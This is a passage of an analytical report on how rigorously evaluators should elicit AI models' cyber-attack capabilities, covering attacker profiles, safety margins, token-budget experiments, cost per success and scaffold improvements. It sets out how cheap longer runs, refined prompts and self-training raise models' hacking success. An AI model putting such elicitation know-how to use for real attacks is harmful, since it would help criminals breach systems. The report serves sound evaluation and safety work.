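An expert has to build a tool only once. If the expert then publishes, sells or loses control of it, a novice can use it for little more than the cost of running it. Evaluators who match a novice therefore have to consider what tools a novice can obtain, and an expert's result this year may be a fair forecast of a novice's result next year. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept this point, although they want evaluators to model realistic attackers. They write that the risk would rise considerably if someone released open-source tools that automated the later stages of a ransomware attack. The weight this argument deserves depends on how fast such tools spread among real attackers.

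Only some kinds of effort spread this way. A scaffold, a set of prompts and the weights of a fine-tuned open model are files anyone can copy. A specialist's skill at seeing why a run has stalled is much harder to pass on, and a fine-tuned version of a closed model normally stays on the developer's servers. So the argument justifies testing a novice scenario with the best scaffold likely to become public, but not assuming the novice can do everything the evaluators can.

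A model also stays in use while elicitation improves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites Glazunov and Brand, who raised scores on the security benchmark CyberSecEval 2 by up to twenty times by letting models use tools and reason step by step. A developer who had released a model based on the earlier scores might have chosen far too few safeguards. On this view, evaluators should find as many improvements as they can before release, because outsiders will keep looking for them afterwards.

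But even a maximum test can't cover future techniques, so the developer needs to either add an allowance above the measured score or retest regularly. CyberSecEval 2 is also more an argument against careless testing than one for testing at the maximum, since an ordinary attacker can easily have a model use tools and reason step by step. And if the model is closed, its developer can respond to a new technique by tightening the safeguards.

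That remedy isn't available once the developer no longer controls the weights. Zhang emphasises that a developer who publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them, monitor their use or repair the safeguards later. The relevant attackers then include everyone who will ever download the model, using whatever techniques they have by then. Zhang concludes that developers should describe these attackers carefully before release. One could equally conclude that developers should test as hard as they can instead of guessing about attackers. Theft of the weights creates the same difficulty, and both METR and the Google DeepMind researchers mention it as a reason for strong elicitation.

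How far this extends to closed models depends on who could steal them. Zhang quotes Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind judges there that the poorly and moderately funded actors who would gain most from a model are unlikely to be as good at stealing it as groups at RAND's OC3 level. If that is also true of hacking, an evaluator need not assume that a novice can fine-tune a well-guarded model, unless a more capable thief publishes the weights. For open models, an evaluator who tries to match the strongest future user will end up testing at the maximum, so the two positions largely lead to the same test.

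Guesses about attackers are also suspect because companies can skew them. METR warned in 2024 that when a test has raised concern, developers might face intense pressure to design the follow-up to get the result they want. Assuming a weaker attacker is an easy way to do this, since it justifies putting less effort into drawing out the model's hacking ability, which lowers the score.

Existing policies leave many such choices open. Zhang collected every description of an attacker in twelve companies' frameworks as they stood in April 2026. For cyber attacks, Amazon referred to a moderately skilled person with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject. The start-up Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker. Zhang also asks whether five or a hundred attempts would better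 represent what a given attacker can sustain, which can't be determined from a label such as "low-skilled".

Companies can prevent much of this by committing in advance. Zhang wants them to publish the attacker profile before the test, have an outside body check that the test conformed to it, and record both in a public registry like the one economists use for trials. Maximum elicitation needs similar checks, because a company that stops after a week can say it did its best. METR's basic criterion, which would work for either approach, is whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the score. METR suggests that another team should ideally try.

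Missing a danger may also do far more harm than raising a false alarm. Suppose an unnecessary safeguard causes a loss of 1 unit and a missed danger causes a loss of 19. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, leaving the safeguard out has an expected loss of 19p, and adding it has an expected loss of 1 − p. The developer should add it whenever p is above 5%, and so shouldn't dismiss a high score just because the test was generous. METR recommended being very conservative when setting thresholds for similar reasons, since its test was uncertain and a developer could pause to gather more information. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) defends testing models without their safeguards, even when attackers are extremely unlikely to get past them, as preparation for the worst case.

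False alarms also do harm, particularly in security, where attackers and defenders use the same capabilities. CSIS argues against restricting cyber-capable models too heavily. It reports that Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days after agents from OpenAI's tests broke into its systems. Under the cost argument, a developer must be cautious somewhere in the process, but it can do that without maximum elicitation, by setting a lower threshold or adding a larger margin to the score.

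Finally, even an evaluator's maximum may fall short of what a state could do. Zhang suggests that evaluators who spend trivial sums may systematically underestimate attackers with moderate or large budgets. Zhang also reports a similar difficulty at Anthropic, which in February 2026, after extensive tests, couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. If the best available test may already understate what such an attacker could do with a model, evaluators have a good reason not to weaken it further.

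Someone who favours matching can agree with all of this, because matching a state would take at least as much effort as the evaluator can manage. Under either position, the evaluator must then estimate what the state could add, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft would have evaluators do. The argument doesn't address how hard to test when the attacker is a lone amateur.

### Positions in between

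The arguments for each approach hold for different attackers, so evaluators have reason to combine the two, which they can do in several ways.

Evaluators can test at the maximum and then discount the result for weaker attackers, which fits the same U.S. guidance. The most reliable way to set the discount is to measure it. Once specialists have fine-tuned the model and built a scaffold, evaluators can rerun the test without the fine-tuning, and then again with an ordinary public scaffold. This takes more computing but hardly any more specialist time, which is the scarcer resource. Estimating the discount by judgement instead lets a company shrink the score as easily as it could by choosing a convenient attacker. Any discount also goes out of date when somebody publishes a tool equivalent to what the specialists built.

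Alternatively, evaluators can work to a fixed level of effort and add a safety margin for what they didn't try. METR proposed the best-developed version of this approach in its March 2024 guidelines. Evaluators first train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold available. They then run it on practice tasks, sort its failures by type, and handle each type differently.

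Some failures were spurious, meaning a small fix would remove them on almost any task. For example, the scaffold might cut off the instructions, or the model might refuse on ethical grounds or submit an unchecked answer with most of its token budget left. Evaluators were to fix such failures even in the final test, or count the run as a success. Real failures had no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstood a difficult technical concept. Evaluators tried to reduce these on the practice tasks but left any that appeared in the final test. METR called a failure a trade-off if an easy fix for one task might hurt performance on another. For example, a model that reasons so carefully that it runs out of tokens could be told to hurry, but it might then make mistakes on other tasks. Evaluators could treat these failures as spurious, or try to reduce them on the practice tasks and accept any that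 remained.

This procedure let evaluators stop once they had removed the spurious failures and addressed the five most important causes of the rest, even if new ones kept appearing. They then had to declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that their safety margin was large enough. They also counted easily fixed failures as successes, which credited the model with improvements that a determined attacker would make, without the evaluators having to make them all.

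METR's *Autonomy evals guide* explains that METR aimed for a compromise between safety and cost. METR acknowledged that its evidence was weak, since it had not yet run a full evaluation by this method or confirmed by experiment that the kinds of failure behaved as it expected. To estimate the margin, METR (2024) ran preliminary experiments on agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Those models are now old, and it is doubtful that a margin measured on them would suit a current model.

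The unit of the margin also matters. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, developers have set margins either in months or in effective compute, a measure of training that accounts for better algorithms as well as more computing power. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* describes a way to put scaffolds and fine-tuning on a similar scale, by estimating how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a new scaffold is worth five times the compute, a margin of four times would not cover it.

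A margin in months is easier to understand, but how much progress it has to cover depends on how fast the field is moving. CSIS cites AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. At that pace, a six-month margin has to cover at least one doubling, and probably more.

A margin also has to suit the model. An allowance for better tools that was right for Sonnet 3.5, which depended on its toolkit, might be too large for Sonnet 4.5, or too small if the newer model can make good use of tools that the older one couldn't operate.

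A third possibility is to report performance at several levels of effort. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei uses "bubble" to mean the range of ability an attacker could reach by modifying a model or its scaffold, and proposes curves that show the success rate for each amount spent on computing. The eight hours of computing in the Princeton experiment cost less than $36, so a curve that starts at a few dollars can show a substantial rise even at low spending. Wei adds that such a curve could help courts in negligence cases decide whether a harmful modification was foreseeable.

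Evaluators would need separate curves for targets that can and can't be reset. If a target can't be reset, Wei and colleagues expect attackers to spend their money improving the agent on a copy of the target and then try once, instead of paying for repeated tries. The same $1,000 can therefore lead to very different success rates depending on whether the target can be reset.

Computing is an imperfect measure of effort, as Wei acknowledges. Four weeks of a specialist's time would appear on the curve only if evaluators put a price on it, and an attacker with money might still not find the specialist. A curve also doesn't determine whether a model needs more safeguards. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends fitting the scoring method to the decision it serves, and a release decision is usually a yes or a no, so someone still has to choose which point on the curve to compare with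 the threshold. Even so, a curve seems the most useful of these options, because readers who disagree about the attacker can all use the same measurements.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer tests a model on a cyber range. The model completes the range in 10% of runs with a public scaffold, in 35% after specialists spend four weeks working on the prompts and scaffold, and in 60% after they also fine-tune it, which is the highest rate they can achieve. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards if the model completes the range in at least 50% of runs.

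| Position | Score used | Stronger safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Match a low-skilled criminal | 10% | No |
| Match a criminal group with specialists but no means of fine-tuning | 35% | No |
| Match a state | 60% | Yes |
| Test at the maximum | 60% | Yes |
| Test at the maximum and discount by tier | 60% for states, 35% for criminal groups, 10% for low-skilled criminals | Against states only |
| Four expert weeks plus a margin of 10 percentage points | 45% | No |
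| Four expert weeks plus a margin of 20 percentage points | 55% | Yes |
| Report the curve | 10%, 35% and 60% | Depends on the point chosen |

Evaluators in this example could agree on the measurements and still disagree about the safeguards. An evaluator who discounts by tier gets the most specific answer, which is that only an attacker who can fine-tune the model reaches the threshold. The developer might then concentrate on protecting the weights and leave ordinary access as it is. If the evaluator uses a fixed level of effort, the verdict depends on whether the margin exceeds 15 points. An evaluator who stopped after four weeks wouldn't know that fine-tuning added 25 points.

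Suppose someone publishes the expert scaffold. If a low-skilled criminal can run it, and has access to the model without its safeguards, the relevant score rises from 10% to 35%. An evaluator matching that criminal would still recommend no extra safeguards, although the model is now three and a half times as likely to succeed in the criminal's hands. The score for the criminal group is also out of date, since its specialists can start from the published scaffold and spend their four weeks improving it. The maximum score remains 60% until someone finds a further improvement. On a curve, the 35% point moves to the left, because attackers no longer have to pay for the expert work.

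The threshold in this policy applies to single runs, which may not be the right unit. If the target can be reset and each run has an independent 10% chance of success, seven tries give a 52% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁷). With the published scaffold, two tries give 58%. Independence is a safer assumption here than it was on CyberGym, because every run faces the same range. A patient, low-skilled criminal with a resettable target could therefore have a better than 50% chance of success even before anyone publishes the scaffold.

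The number of attackers can matter more than these success rates. If 1,000 criminals each try once with the public scaffold, at a 10% success rate, the expected number of successes is 100, compared with 3 for five states that each try once at 60%. If the criminals could also get the expert scaffold, their expected number of successes would rise to 350.

These totals treat all successes as equally harmful, which they probably aren't. Each success by a state would have to be about 33 times as harmful as one by a criminal for the five states to do as much expected damage as the 1,000 criminals at 10%. That is conceivable if the states attack power grids and the criminals attack small businesses. A state would also rarely stop at one attempt, and with about 33 attempts each, the five states would match the criminals' 100 successes. The totals also assume that real targets are as easy as the range,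 and a defended network would lower both.

A single threshold for every attacker doesn't account for how many attackers there are. Suppose the developer is willing to accept ten expected successes. If 1,000 criminals try once each, the acceptable success rate is 1%. Five states trying once each would stay under the limit even if they always succeeded. In the original example, a maximum test would trigger safeguards that might also stop many of the criminals, but only because fine-tuning happened to raise the score above 50%. If the score had reached only 45%, the developer would have added no safeguards under either matched or maximum elicitation, and the criminals would still have had 100 expected successes. To prevent that, the developer would need a much lower threshold for numerous attackers and a score measured with the tools those attackers have.

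## Experiments on longer runs and larger budgets

Running a model for longer takes hardly any skill, so whether an attacker with little money can do it depends mainly on the cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports experiments the institute ran with Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can attack computer systems.

### How much the longer runs added

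AISI and Irregular each gave some of their private tasks to models released before November 2025 and to models released that month. Irregular keeps its tasks private so that models are unlikely to have memorised the solutions in training. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* gives examples of its tasks, such as reverse-engineering a custom network protocol or combining several flaws into one working attack.

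AISI let each attempt use up to 50 million tokens. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, in each of which the model acts and sees the result. A model can't process that much text at once, so AISI used compaction, in which software condenses the earlier part of a run to make room for more, and Irregular did something similar.

Both older and newer models did better with more budget, but the newer ones gained more and could make use of 10 to 50 times the budgets evaluators usually allow. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as too hard for the models. Earlier models had mostly levelled off quickly, because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from mistakes and planned poorly over long stretches.

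The success rates AISI measured rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens per attempt, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 20 to 40 million tokens therefore adds about as much as going from 10 to 20 million, at twice the price. This trend must eventually level off because success rates can't exceed 100%, but the newer models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

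The runs were cheap. AISI paid about $10 per run on average with the 50 million limit, and less than $60 for the most expensive run. Irregular's average cost per run was under $1 on easier tasks and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, though a few of the hardest came close to $100.

AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show that budget matters but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more runs. It also couldn't separate the models' contribution from the scaffold's, although models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used a large budget. All the tasks were cyber tasks, and AISI cites METR results suggesting that some software engineering tasks don't show the same continued improvement.

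Later work by AISI researchers supports that last caveat in part. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models larger budgets on five benchmarks outside security and compared the results with AISI's cyber data. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering problems, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points. On TerminalBench, where models work through a command line, going from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 points. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, by contrast, all ten models were still improving at 50 million. (If the March figure refers to the same 71 tasks, 8% of them is about six, which is a small number to base a rule on.)

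The difference may come more from the starting budget than from the subject. Evaluators already give software tasks millions of tokens, so their results already include the easy gains. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from July 2026, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

Extra tokens can also be wasted on a bad plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examines agents that were told to train other models. On harder tasks, they spent the additional budget refining their initial strategy, even when the task needed a different one. This may be less of a problem in hacking, because a model can check whether its exploit runs. AISI's software also told the models whether they had completed the task. An attacker inside a real network would often get a less clear signal,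 so a larger budget may help less there.

### Longer tasks need longer runs

The follow-up offers an explanation for the steady rise. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI looked for the shortest successful run by any model and compared its length in tokens with the time a skilled person would need. The two rose together, roughly as a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. The scatter around this trend is wide, and AISI expects the figures to change as models become more efficient.

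If this is right, a fixed budget is more than enough for short tasks and too small for long ones, and each increase lets the model complete more of the longer tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this effect from the effect of using more compute on a task of the same size. The distinction affects how far AISI's logarithmic rule applies to other tests. If most of the gain comes from completing longer tasks, the slope depends on how many long tasks the evaluator includes, and scores on a suite of short puzzles would level off early even for a very capable model.

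An attacker may not need a large budget to use many tokens. A run of 50 million tokens is far above a limit of 2 million, but at $10 it costs a small fraction of a specialist's wage for a task that would take the specialist a full working day.

### What one success costs

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes that evaluators report cost per success alongside the success rate. Even a 1% success rate can be dangerous, because at $1 a run it means an average of $100 per success, which many attackers could afford.

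In Irregular's tests, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs on a task involving a misused cryptographic scheme. Each run cost $3.81, or $224 per success on average. On a task that required moving through a network and exploiting a publicly known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat such tasks as practically solved.

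That conclusion is reasonable for the first task, but the second figure may be very uncertain. One success in 24 runs, or two in 48, would give a rate of 4.16%. With one success in 24, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 21%, so at $40 a run the cost per success could be anywhere from $190 to $38,000. An amateur could afford $190, but $38,000 would exceed the whole budget of a professional hacker at RAND's second level.

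Cost per success also depends on where the evaluator stops each run. With a very small budget per run, almost every run fails, so the evaluator pays for many attempts and gets few or no successes. As the budget grows, more runs succeed and the cost per success falls. Past a certain point it rises again, because the extra money goes mainly to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks.

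Successful runs of the network task cost $7.15 on average, compared with an overall average of $40.18, because a run stops when it reaches the goal but can otherwise continue to the limit of 1,000 iterations. If no successful run cost more than $10, an attacker who abandoned every run that reached $10 would pay at most about $240 per success instead of $965.

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, found a similar rise with limits set in dollars. They ran DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with openly available weights, three times on each of the 39 capture-the-flag tasks in the public benchmark Cybench. With up to $2.10 per attempt, it succeeded 86.4% of the time. When they replayed the same runs and counted any that cost more than $0.80 as failures, the rate fell to 76.1%. Dividing the total bill by the number of successful attempts gives about $0.34 per success at the lower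 limit and $0.48 at the higher. (Their own figures, $1.03 and $1.45, appear to divide the bill for all three rounds by the number of tasks solved in one round.) The twelve additional successes at the higher limit cost about $1.54 each, more than four times the average at the lower limit.

Other models responded differently to the same change. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 percentage points from spending above $0.80, while GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 because it had already solved most of its tasks for less. An evaluator therefore can't apply one model's best stopping point to another.

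### Fifty short attempts or two long ones

AISI illustrates the danger of small budgets with a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% of the time at 50 million. These figures help show how an attacker would spend a fixed sum. Suppose cost is proportional to tokens and a run of 50 million costs $10, AISI's average. A run of 2 million then costs $0.40. One success costs $8 with short runs ($0.40 / 0.05) and about $33 with long ones ($10 / 0.3), so short runs appear to cost about a quarter as much.

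An attacker with $20 could buy fifty short attempts or two long ones. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 92% with the short attempts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) and 51% with the long ones (1 − 0.7²). But an average of 5% may also mean that the model always solves the same 5% of tasks and never solves the rest. In that case, an attacker facing a randomly chosen task has a 5% chance of success however many short attempts they make.

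| How the successes are distributed | Fifty short attempts | Two long attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has the same chance on every attempt | 92% | 51% |
| Short: a quarter of tasks at 20% each; long: half of tasks at 60% each | 25% | 42% |
| The model solves the same tasks every time | 5% | 30% |

Long attempts do better in the second and third rows, even though they cost more per success. An attacker who knows only the average success rates can't tell which row applies.

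AISI's data probably can't settle this either, because AISI ran each capture-the-flag task five times per model. If a short attempt has a 5% chance of solving a task, all five will fail 77% of the time, so a task that the model rarely solves looks much like one it can't solve on that budget. For long tasks, the link between human time and tokens suggests that many short attempts have no chance of success. For example, repeated attempts at 2 million tokens would be no use on The Last Ones, which no model in AISI's tests finished on fewer than 30 million. On shorter tasks the answer probably lies in between, as it did for Anthropic's thirty tries on CyberGym.

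McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones on the same total token budget, though not on cyber tasks. Ten attempts did better than one only once the total reached somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, and between 23 and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Each short attempt therefore needed roughly 500,000 to 3 million tokens before splitting the budget improved results. The newest models gained least from splitting, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten attempts than with one.

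The assumption about prices also somewhat favours the short attempts. Many runs end before the 50 million token limit, so AISI's $10 buys fewer than 50 million tokens on average, and a full 2 million would cost more than $0.40. Prices also differ by type of token. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) counts text the model has already processed and the provider has stored at a tenth of the weight of new input, and text the model writes at double the weight of new input. A long run probably rereads more stored text, which would make it cheaper per token than a short one.

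Under the logarithmic rule, the cost per success is lowest when the token budget is about 2.7 times t₀, the budget at which successes first appear. The success rate at budget t is proportional to ln(t/t₀), so the cost per success is proportional to t/ln(t/t₀), which is lowest when t is e times t₀. A curve through AISI's two illustrative points has t₀ at about 1 million tokens, so the cost per success is lowest at a limit of just under 3 million. At that limit, the model succeeds about 8% of the time and each success costs a little over $7.

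AISI suggests that evaluators look for this lowest point to get the best estimate of capability without overspending. But in the illustration, an evaluator who stopped there would report 8% for a model that can reach 30%. The lowest point is therefore a poor measure of capability, though it is a good guide to how an attacker with many chances would spend money.

How many chances an attacker gets depends on the target. Irregular thinks cost per success is a suitable measure for attackers who go after many systems and don't mind failing at most of them. Such an attacker could spend the $20 on fifty different targets and expect 2.5 successes, compared with 0.6 from one long attempt on each of two targets. These expected totals are the same in all three rows of the table because the attacker tries each target only once. A state that wants to enter one particular network, where a failed attempt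 might alert the defenders, would choose the long run. For an additional $9.60, which hardly matters to a state, the long run raises the chance of success on the only attempt from 5% to 30%.

### Budget limits on ranges and in trend figures

Multi-step ranges depend on long runs even more than puzzles do. AISI ran models on The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens. Completing the range took at least 30 million, so a limit of 10 million would have produced no complete attacks. With the larger budgets, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

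The results are less dramatic when measured by partial progress rather than by completed runs. Of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on the range, three were still advancing at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off, probably because the remaining steps were too hard for it, and Mythos Preview, the newest, had levelled off after completing most of the steps. To count as still advancing, a model had to gain only one percentage point, about a third of one of the range's 32 steps, for each tenfold increase in tokens. AISI also made fewer runs beyond 10 million tokens in its first test of Mythos Preview, so its curves from that test are less certain above that budget.

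AISI nevertheless uses a much smaller limit to track progress over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long an expert would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI limits every attempt to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, which it acknowledges understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models would succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon, and keeping the limit constant lets it compare models from different years.

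GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in the suite on every attempt within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It sometimes failed the sixth, but solved it every time once AISI removed the limit. Someone who saw only the capped results would have mistaken those failures for a weakness in the model.

In July, AISI estimated the horizons again with 50 million tokens. For the most capable models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. In February, AISI had estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months, so changing the budget affected the result about as much as a year of progress would. The 14-hour estimate is partly an extrapolation, because in May the longest task in the suite took an expert 12 hours.

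The larger budget also made progress look faster. For models from the preceding year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a long run. A developer who sets a six-month safety margin from the trend at 2.5 million tokens would therefore allow for slower growth in capability than an attacker with $10 per run would see.

A small, constant limit can still be justified for comparing results from one year to the next, but it is harder to justify as a description of any attacker. AISI doesn't claim that it describes one.

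### Who can afford a long run

At these prices, an evaluator can't use run length to tell most attackers apart. The $1,000 budget at RAND's lowest level would buy 100 of AISI's average runs, or at least 16 of the most expensive. It would just cover one expected success on Irregular's $965 task. Even the largest runs may fit within that budget. AISI mentions a model that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild an existing program from scratch, which would cost $200 at $0.20 per million tokens. But the newest models can be much more expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range cost about $2.30 per million tokens. At that rate, a billion tokens would cost $2,300, which is over the lowest level's budget but well within the second's.

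A separate project tested something closer to a real attack. AISI found that a leading model could, for less than £150 in tokens, discover a five-step route by which an ordinary user of a misconfigured system could reach other people's data. The whole project used less than £1,000, excluding the time AISI's engineers spent setting it up and checking the results.

A poor attacker is more likely to lack other things, such as a model that will comply. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused every Cybench task and GPT-5.6 Sol initially refused about nine in ten, while DeepSeek v4 Flash refused none. An amateur with $20 could therefore run an open model at length today but might get nothing from a more capable closed one.

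Another obstacle is the software that keeps a long run going. It is a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, and the compaction they used on the non-cyber benchmarks comes with AISI's free evaluation software. Irregular still expects an unskilled attacker who can't reproduce the test setup to pay more per success than the evaluator did, though a skilled attacker with better tools might pay less. Irregular therefore recommends adding a buffer to the measured cost, but doesn't say how large it should be.

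So even an evaluator who matches their effort to a low-skilled criminal's should allow runs of tens of millions of tokens. The evaluator could represent the criminal's limits by restricting the scaffold, expert help or access to the model without safeguards, which are all harder to buy than tokens.

Evaluators pay more than any single attacker because they must cover many tasks and repeat each one. Running 71 tasks five times at $10 a run costs $3,550 per model, which any large developer can afford. Testing becomes expensive when successes are rare. If a model solves a task 1.7% of the time, an evaluator needs about 175 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Those runs cost $1,750 for one task and about $124,000 for 71 such tasks. An attacker who cares about only one of those tasks can stop at the first success, which takes 59 runs and costs $590 on average.

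Each repeat of a longer test uses more compute. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, and presents a program that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks such as mathematics problems and writing exercises, the program cut the planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. AISI recognises that stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare, so the program requires more data when the estimated rate is below 1%. The reduction would probably be smaller on hard hacking tasks, where rare successes matter most.

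Evaluators can also save money by using one set of long runs to measure success at every smaller budget. If they record how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded, as McFadyen and colleagues did, they can calculate the success rate at 2, 10 or 50 million tokens without paying for more runs. The rates for small budgets may be slightly too low, since a model might work differently if it knew its budget was small, and Kassianik and colleagues didn't tell their agents about the spending limit.

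Readers can use such results only if evaluators publish the limits. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed for the five benchmarks outside security, 42 did not report a token budget. AISI asks evaluators to state their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from one that ran out of budget.

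## Experiments on scaffolds, prompts and expert teams

Running a model for longer takes little skill, but better prompts and scaffolds have usually come from people who know both hacking and AI models. In a Princeton experiment, Wei and colleagues tested how much of that work a model can do on itself. They gave a simulated attacker a small, fixed amount of compute and no outside help, then compared how much the attacker gained from different ways of using the compute.

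### What $36 of computing buys

The attacker used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a 2024 model with open weights, in an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag tasks. The tasks came from InterCode, a set of 100 puzzles from a competition for high-school students. Wei and colleagues removed ten that had become unsolvable, mostly because they depended on servers that no longer run. They divided the rest into 54 tasks for practice and 36 for the final test, with a similar mix of difficulty in each.

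The unimproved agent solved 58% of the test tasks in a single attempt of up to 20 turns. To raise that score, the attacker had eight GPU-hours (eight hours on one H100 graphics processor), which cost less than $36. That budget had to cover all 36 test tasks, or about $1 per task. The attacker could spend it in five ways.

| Way to improve the agent | When the attacker pays | Works if the target allows only one try? | What eight GPU-hours allow |
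|---|---|---|---|
| Make more attempts | During the attack | No | Up to 33 attempts of 20 turns each |
| Allow more turns per attempt | During the attack | Yes | More than enough: gains stop at 40 turns, after 2.5 GPU-hours |
| Refine the prompt after each failure | During the attack | No | Up to 15 attempts |
| Train the model on its own successes | Before the attack | Yes | One round of training, then up to three attempts |
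| Have the model rewrite its own workflow | Before the attack | Yes | About three rewrites and a final run |

To refine a prompt, the model reads the record of its last failure and writes down one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The software adds these notes to the prompt for the next attempt. To rewrite the workflow, the model instead changes the code that determines how the agent plans and uses its tools. The attacker keeps the version that does best on the practice tasks.

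Preparation before an attack can help against many targets. Collecting the practice runs and training on them took about 6 GPU-hours, or $27. An attacker with only this budget would spend three quarters of it on that preparation. Spread over 1,000 similar targets, the preparation would cost less than three cents per target. The notes from prompt refinement help only with the target they came from.

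Prompt refinement gave the best result, a relative gain of more than 40% over the baseline (from 58% to over 81%). Part of the gain comes from having more tries, because the baseline allows one attempt and the improved figure allows up to 15. But refinement also beat plain repetition, even though the budget covered fewer than half as many attempts with refinement.

An attacker who gets only one try at a target can still give the model more turns or prepare in advance, but preparation uses up most of a small budget.

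Self-training needed little data. The model attempted each practice task once, solved 33, and trained on those successful runs. After five passes through the data, it did better on the test tasks than the original model, however many attempts it had. After ten passes, it was more likely to solve a practice task on a single attempt, but it did worse with many attempts because they had become too similar. The single-attempt gain may be partly memorisation, since the model had trained on those tasks. Wei warns that developers who offer fine-tuning as a service give attackers many more options.

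These gains may not be the same size for current models or harder targets. Wei and colleagues tested one model on school-level puzzles, and each test task accounts for 2.8 percentage points of the score. Their confidence intervals cover the variation between runs but not the choice of tasks. Recent models can also solve much harder challenges. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025) describes challenges at leading competitions that GPT-5 solved but fewer than 10% of human teams did.

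The ban on outside help makes the simulated attacker weaker than many real attackers, who could search the web or read the failed runs themselves. But the simulated attacker also had an advantage, because its practice tasks came from the same competition as the test. A criminal preparing to attack a company's network would first have to learn enough about it to build a realistic copy to practice on.

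### What skilled people add

Skilled people had already scored higher on the same puzzles. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, used AI agents to solve 81 of 85 InterCode tasks, or 95%. This is the five-week project that Petrov and Volkov later cited, though the 92% in their citation is for a version that used only GPT-4o. Google DeepMind had earlier solved 29% of the tasks with Gemini 1.0, and the benchmark's creators had solved 40% with GPT-4.

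Those comparisons mix different models and task lists, so the team's own runs show the effect of elicitation better. On the same 85 tasks, GPT-4o solved 30% in one attempt and 50% in ten, using a setup close to the benchmark's original one. With the improved scaffold and only five attempts, it reached 92%. Repeated attempts added about 20 points, and the better scaffold and longer runs added at least another 40.

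Much of that improvement came from removing handicaps. The original setup limited the model to ten steps, showed it only its last five actions, and cut every result to 500 characters. Turtayev and colleagues let it see its whole history, installed the tools it had tried to use, and had it write down its reasoning before each action.

They then removed one component at a time. Without the feature that kept the model's commands in a valid format, the agent solved 73 tasks instead of 81. It solved four fewer tasks when its turns were cut from 30 to 10, and three fewer without the extra tools. A more elaborate method, in which the agent explored several lines of attack and kept the most promising, did no better than the simpler design. The team's skill seems to have been mainly in noticing what got in the model's way, and METR would class several of those obstacles as spurious failures.

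Some of the successes may come from memorization. An agent built on an older model occasionally submitted flags that belonged to other tasks, which suggests that parts of the benchmark were in its training data. When the researchers asked an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right. Seven of those took only a turn or two, so the tasks may just have been easy, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the agent had memorized the flags.

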